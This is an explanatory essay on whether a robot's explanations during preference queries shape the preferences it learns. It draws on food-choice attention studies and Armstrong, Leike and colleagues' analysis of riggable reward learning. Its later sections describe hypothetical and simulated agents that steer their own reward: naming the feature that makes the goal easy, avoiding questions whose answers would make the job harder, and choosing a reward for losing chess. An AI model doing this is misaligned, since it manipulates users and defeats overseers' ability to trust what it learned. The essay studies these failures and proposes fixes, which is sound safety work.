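An experiment with assigned goals could measure the hint's effect directly. Participants would learn that distance to the apple doesn't matter, then compare two paths that differ only in that distance. They should choose each path about half the time. If naming the apple made most of them choose the path farther from it, that preference would have come from the message rather than their assigned goals.

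### Remedies that researchers have tested

Removing the verdict is the best-supported approach, but its benefit disappeared when Jain and colleagues repeated the fact-checking experiment with people who had become better at the task. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and the complete output, including the fact-checker's confidence, lowered it from 74.1% to 70.0%. When people can already do a task, they make fewer mistakes for help to correct and give more right answers that misleading help can change.

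For a coffee path, the equivalent of a quotation might be a label showing how close the mug gets to the laptop. But for someone who only wants the mug far away, that number would more or less be the answer.

Showing the fact-checkers arguments for both sides made them less likely to follow a wrong verdict. But it didn't help them when the verdict was right, possibly because there was so much text that they ignored it.

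Paying people for accuracy has worked poorly. In the fact-checking experiment, a bonus raised unaided people's accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but it did not stop people from following the AI's wrong verdicts when they saw them. Beck and colleagues also found no clear benefit from a bonus, though only the top 10% of their participants could earn it.

People can accept more of an AI's errors when rejecting its answers takes extra work. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those participants accepted more incorrect figures, since accepting was now quickest. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. A robot that asked for a reason only when the user chose the unexpected path would create the same incentive to agree.

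Warnings alone are not enough either. The fact-checkers read several times that the AI's output could be misleading, and they still followed its wrong verdicts. The warnings may have helped somewhat, but the study had no group without them for comparison.

Another remedy is to have people answer before they see the suggestion. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. But the students in the persuasion experiments all answered first and still often changed their minds. Those experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell from them how much answering first helped.

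For preference queries, answering before reading the explanation would have another advantage. Suppose the user chooses B, reads the request to focus on the laptop, and then chooses A. The robot could treat her first answer as an overall judgement and her second as a judgement about the laptop. The first would reflect her trade-off between features, which can be lost when she answers after an explanation. The change in her answer would suggest that the message had influenced her.

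Asking for two answers on every pair would double the number of clicks, and some people might repeat their first answer to seem consistent. The robot could limit both problems by asking for two answers on only a few pairs and leaving some time between the two answers.

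## Can directing attention change the preference it is meant to measure?

Suppose a user reads "focus on the distance to the laptop" and starts choosing paths that avoid the laptop. She may have overlooked something she already cared about, or she may have had no real view until the message prompted one. Experiments with food show that a short cue can change what people choose to eat, even when they are asked to pick what they prefer. Much of that change seems to disappear once the cue is removed, but the experiments don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters most when a robot picks the message, because it can then influence the preference it is trying to learn.

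### Stable weights or preferences made on the spot

On one view, people already have fairly stable weights for each feature, and a cue corrects their neglect of some features. Another view is that people partly build a preference while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind, so a cue supplies some of those considerations. Psychologists call these constructed preferences. Paul Slovic developed the idea in the 1990s, as did John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade. People were more willing to take a risky gamble when the larger payoffs appeared in larger type, which supports this second view.

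A user's choices alone can't show whether a message drew her attention to a preference she already had or changed that preference, because both would produce the same clicks. Suppose her choices imply a weight of 0.2 for distance to the laptop before the message and 0.6 after it. Her weight may have been 0.6 all along, and she had been giving distance only a third of the attention it deserved. Or she may have had only a vague concern, which the message made stronger.

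If people can accurately report how much weight they give each attribute, that would be good evidence that their weights are stable. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes or films that varied on nine attributes, then report how much each attribute had counted. The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. People also described their own choices more accurately than did observers who had seen the same choices.

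That result is more encouraging than the choice-blindness experiment, in which people defended answers they had never given. But it shows only that people knew what they had just done. Someone could settle on a set of weights during the first few choices, apply them to the rest and report them correctly. About half of the participants choosing homes relied on a single attribute, and they might have relied on a different one on another day.

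### Cues that change what people eat

An early experiment on attention cues tested 33 hungry people who weren't dieting. They saw 180 foods and said whether they wanted to eat each one, knowing that one answer, picked at random, would be acted on. Before each set of ten foods, a screen asked them to consider healthiness, taste, or whatever came to mind. The instructions stressed that they should always choose what they preferred.

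People said yes to 50% of the foods when given no specific cue and 34% when given the health cue. With the health cue, they turned down more of the unhealthy foods and accepted more of the foods they rated healthy but not tasty. The taste cue had no significant effect on whether they said yes.

This asymmetry fits the idea that cues remind people of features they neglect. People presumably think about taste anyway, so a reminder adds little, while healthiness is easier to forget. But the health cue also made taste count for less, which a simple reminder shouldn't do.

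Wilson, HajiHosseini and Hutcherson (2021) found the same thing in a larger experiment with 50 people, reported in *Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects*. They estimated how strongly each quality predicted people's answers. With the health cue, the estimate for healthiness rose from 0.05 to 0.24 and the estimate for taste fell from 0.30 to 0.18. More careless answering can't explain this, because it would have lowered both.

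Cues could change a person's answers even if their weights are stable, because attention is limited and looking harder at one feature may mean looking less at another. But the cued answers would then be distorted as well, so there would be no special reason to treat them as the person's real preference.

Repeating the task doesn't resolve this. Barakchian, Raja Beharelle and Hare (2021), in *Healthy decisions in the cued-attribute food choice paradigm have high test-retest reliability*, had 23 people choose between pairs of foods in five sessions over two weeks. In the first session, the fitted weights without a health cue were 0.89 for taste and −0.13 for health. With the cue, they were 0.32 for taste and 0.90 for health. The cue also seemed to change the order in which people considered taste and health. Without it, taste began to affect the decision about 0.18 seconds before health did,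 but with it, health began to do so slightly earlier than taste.

The differences between cued and uncued choices narrowed a little after the first session and then held steady. Each person's choices were highly repeatable in both conditions. So the same people had two reproducible sets of weights, and either set would have passed a consistency test.

The coffee study may have used a fairly strong form of cue, since one message covered ten queries. *Focusing on Future Consequences Enhances Self-Controlled Dietary Choices* compared two experiments and found that people gave health more weight when cues about long-term consequences stayed the same for a whole block than when the cues changed at random.

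### How much remains after the cue has gone

Wilson, HajiHosseini and Hutcherson also asked people how much they would like to eat each food, once before the task and again about an hour after. Each food had appeared with only one kind of cue, so the researchers could check whether that cue affected the later ratings.

The health cue had a small lasting effect. Healthier foods gained more in the later ratings if they had appeared with the health cue (a coefficient of 0.083) than if they had appeared without a specific cue (0.037). The effect on taste was no longer detectable (p = 0.89). These figures use a different scale and calculation from those during the task, so they don't show what fraction of the health effect remained.

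Barakchian and colleagues found little sign that the health cue affected choices made without it. In those choices, people picked healthy foods slightly more often in the second session than in the first, but no later session differed significantly from the first. If the cue permanently changed people's preferences, or permanently stopped them from neglecting health, five sessions should have had a larger effect.

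Brain-scan results are mixed. The early experiment found that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that tracks how much people value an option, followed healthiness more closely when people saw the health cue. This suggested that the cue had changed the valuation itself. Wilson and colleagues found no significant change of this kind. In their data, the region kept responding to taste regardless of the cue, while a second region, associated with deliberate control, responded more to healthiness. People in whom that second response was stronger tended to show less lasting change, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). Those results look more like people temporarily overriding a preference than acquiring a new one.

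### Looking at one option for longer

Attention can also favour one whole option over another. In three experiments, researchers showed each person pairs of items that the person liked nearly equally. The two items alternated, one appearing for 0.3 seconds at a time and the other for 0.9, until each had appeared six times.

Among 60 people choosing between junk foods, an item's chance of being picked was about 7 percentage points higher when it was shown for longer (p = 0.068). The increase was about 10 points among 98 people choosing art posters (p = 0.003). A third group of 105 people chose between foods that included unpleasant ones such as tinned meat and baby food. Longer showings made them 11 points more likely to choose foods they didn't dislike and 7 points less likely to choose foods they disliked.

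The researchers expected this reversal. In their model, a person keeps a running tally of which option is better, and discounts the option that is out of view:

change in the tally = value of the option in view − θ × value of the other option

Here θ is between 0 and 1. If both options are worth 4 and θ is 0.5, the tally moves by 4 − 2 = 2, towards the option in view. If both are worth −4, it moves by −4 − (−2) = −2, away from the option in view. The reversal also makes it unlikely that participants were just choosing whatever the experimenters seemed to be promoting.

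A preference query usually shows both options together, which should weaken the effect. *Peripheral Visual Information Halves Attentional Choice Biases* tested 50 people with an eye tracker and found that the bias was half as large when both foods stayed visible. The effect also depends on how strongly people prefer one option. In three food experiments, Mormann, Navalpakkam and colleagues found that eye-catching options had a particularly strong advantage when people had no strong preference (*Relative Visual Saliency Differences Induce Sizable Bias in Consumer Choice*).

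A message about the laptop could have a similar side effect if it led a user to replay one path several times to check the distance. These experiments don't show whether it is a mistake to choose an item because one has looked at it longer, since they measured what people chose but not how much they enjoyed it. If looking longer also made people enjoy the item more, choosing it would be reasonable.

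### When thinking about reasons makes judgements worse

More thought doesn't always bring people closer to a good answer. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' ratings of strawberry jams with experts'. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, all the students tasted five jams, then half wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.55 for the students who wrote about their subject and 0.11 for those who analysed the jams.

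A second experiment, in which 243 students chose between college courses, more closely resembles explaining a query. Some students analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler think that giving reasons did harm by drawing people towards considerations that were poor guides to quality, while going through every attribute did harm by making the options seem more alike. A message asking users to weigh all the features might therefore stop them from overlooking some, but also make their choices less decisive.

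The MIT Press Reader article raises two doubts about the jam result. Students may have made their ratings fit the reasons they had just written because they thought the researchers would check. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any, so they may have written about whatever was easiest to remember. In an early version of the study, five people explained each jam right after tasting it, and their ratings were closer to the experts', but that sample is too small to show much.

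Using experts as the standard is also a problem when studying preferences, because a student who likes a jam that experts dislike hasn't made an error. If her ratings move away from the experts' ratings, they haven't necessarily moved away from what she likes. Later satisfaction is a better standard. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that people might have a better-informed attitude after giving reasons, but argue that the change in attitude can leave them less satisfied with what they choose.

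Later experiments on choosing a car suggest that thinking style matters less than the jam results imply. Researchers asked people how important each attribute was, and the MIT Press Reader reports that most people picked the car their own ratings favoured, whether they had deliberated, been distracted or chosen at once. We would expect this if people's weights were stable. But none of these experiments named a feature for people to consider, so they don't show what effect a robot's message would have.

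### Tests that could separate correction from change

Studies with assigned rewards can't show which of the two views is right, because the experimenters set the weights. In the coffee study, a participant's score goes up if a message reminds her to protect the laptop. If the message makes her care about the laptop more than she was instructed to, the extra caution counts as an error. Neither result shows what she would want in her own kitchen.

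A useful test would need people with goals of their own. The simplest version would ask them the same questions later without the message, but the results alone would be hard to interpret. If a user goes back to her old answers, either she is overlooking the laptop again or the message's influence has worn off. If she keeps the new ones, she has either learned to notice the laptop or acquired a concern she didn't have before.

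Adding a second message would help show whether the messages change people's preferences. Half of the participants could answer after a message about the laptop and again after one about the person, and the other half could see the messages in the opposite order. A week later, everyone would choose between pairs of paths without seeing a message first. In each pair, one path would be better for the laptop and the other better for the person. If the messages only made people notice things they already cared about, both groups should make the same trade-off, because both have had both reminders. If the first message helps form the preference, each group should lean towards the feature it heard about first.

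Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other choose the path that protects the laptop. With random assignment, a difference that large would probably come from the order of the messages. A study would need about 97 people per group to detect it reliably if each person gave one answer, far more than the 12 in the coffee study.

The researchers would have to test the messages first, because naming a different feature doesn't always shift people's choices in a different direction. *Health and Pleasure in Consumers' Dietary Food Choices* drew people's attention to either the healthiness or the tastiness of healthy foods. Both cues led to healthier choices, with no significant difference between them.

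Researchers could also show participants pairs they had answered differently after different messages, and ask which answer they stand by. The screen shouldn't show which answer came first or which message went with it, because that could sway them. If people mostly choose the same way regardless of the order of the messages, they probably already had a preference. If the order still predicts which answer they choose, the message has shaped the preference itself. Some people may be unable to choose, in which case the robot would be trying to learn a trade-off that doesn't exist yet.

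### When the learner can influence what it learns

Unlike an experimenter, who can assign messages at random, a robot picks them for a purpose. If the messages change people's preferences, that purpose affects what the robot learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analysed this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* for any machine that learns its reward while pursuing it.

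Their safest category is *uninfluenceable* learning, where the right reward depends only on facts about the world and the machine's actions can only help it find out those facts. In symbols:

P(reward | history) = sum over possible worlds of P(reward | world) × P(world | history)

The history is everything the machine has done and seen. It affects the machine's beliefs about which world it is in, but the link between a world and its reward stays fixed.

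A weaker condition is that the learning process is *unriggable*, which means that the machine's actions cannot change the reward it expects to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes. Otherwise, the process is *riggable*. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still be influenced in individual cases.

The paper's example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on the advice of the first parent they ask. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child's choice of which parent to ask first determines their career.

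Explanations can work in the same way. Suppose path A is better for the laptop and path B is better for the person. The robot can name either feature in its explanation, and it treats the user's click as her overall judgement. If she clicks A, it learns weights of 0.8 for the laptop and 0.6 for the person, and if she clicks B, it learns the reverse. The table shows how often it would learn to put the laptop first with three populations of users.

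| Users | After naming the laptop | After naming the person | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half always put the laptop first and half always put the person first | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Equal numbers always put the laptop first, always put the person first, follow the message, or do the opposite of it | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| Everyone follows the message | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

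Now suppose the laptop never moves but the person keeps walking around, so the robot can score 10 if it learns to put the laptop first and only 1 if it learns to put the person first. If users follow the robot's message, a robot designed to maximize its score will name the laptop every time. It will then score well under the weights it has learned, even though naming the person would have produced the opposite weights just as easily.

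In the middle row, the robot can't raise its average this way, but its message still decides the outcome for half of the users. Armstrong and colleagues show that this can do harm too. In one of their examples, a coin flip decides whether a machine plays chess as white or black. The machine is normally rewarded for winning, but before the flip it can reverse this so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance of being rewarded for a white win stays at 50%, so the process is unriggable, but the machine will choose the reversal because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

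They also trained simulated agents on the parent example, with 10 points for reaching the money, 1 for reaching a stethoscope and a small penalty for each step. When the mother was certain to say banker, the agent first went to ask her, because only her answer could make banking its official goal. It then collected the money and scored 9.5 points instead of 9.9. When both parents were certain to say doctor, the agent avoided them. Without asking, it could treat the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it went for the money. It scored 4.9 points by its own estimate, but −0.1 under the doctor reward.

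A household robot of this kind might never mention the person, because it could predict that the answer would make its job harder. To an observer, it would look just like a robot that had failed to detect a neglected feature.

### Choosing messages for information or for an easier goal

The robot in the coffee study has no incentive to learn goals that are easy to satisfy, because it asks questions only to gain information and plans its path afterwards.

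The populations in the table show how far getting an easy goal can differ from learning about the user. If everyone follows the message, a robot that knows this can predict the click, so even the best message for getting an easy goal gives it no information. With the mixed population, one answer leaves two kinds of user possible, and asking again with the other message shows which kind she is. A robot designed to gain information, with all four kinds of user in its model, would therefore run a small version of the two-message test on its own user.

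But seeking information protects the user only if the robot's model allows for the message's influence on them. A robot that assumes fixed weights would count a click as a full bit of information even if the user follows every message. It could also come to favour persuasive wording, because the information-gain rule values decisive answers. Choices can become more uniform because a message helps people express their preferences or because it talks them into an answer, and tuning the wording for decisive answers wouldn't separate the two.

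As a general fix, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what would have happened without the machine's interference. In their example, a machine told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can tamper with the goal by writing the note itself. It gains nothing by tampering if it is told to maximise the reward the person would have written had it never been switched on. For preference queries, the robot could aim for the weights a user would have expressed in reply to questions without explanations, and treat answers to explained questions as evidence about those weights.

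A drawback of this repair is that somebody has to choose the default. In the simulations, the default was to ask the mother, which made her answer correct by definition. Making plain questions the default would similarly make unprompted answers correct, even if people overlooked the features that the explanation was meant to point out. A designer might instead choose the answers people stand by after seeing both messages, but these would be harder to collect. Either choice would stop the robot from picking its own goal, as long as the designer made it in advance.

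Designers can create the same problem by hand. If a company tries several messages and keeps the one that leads its robots to score highest on their learned rewards, it will tend to choose messages that produce preferences that are easy to satisfy. It could avoid this by scoring the robots against the same standard for every message, such as the answers users gave before seeing any message.
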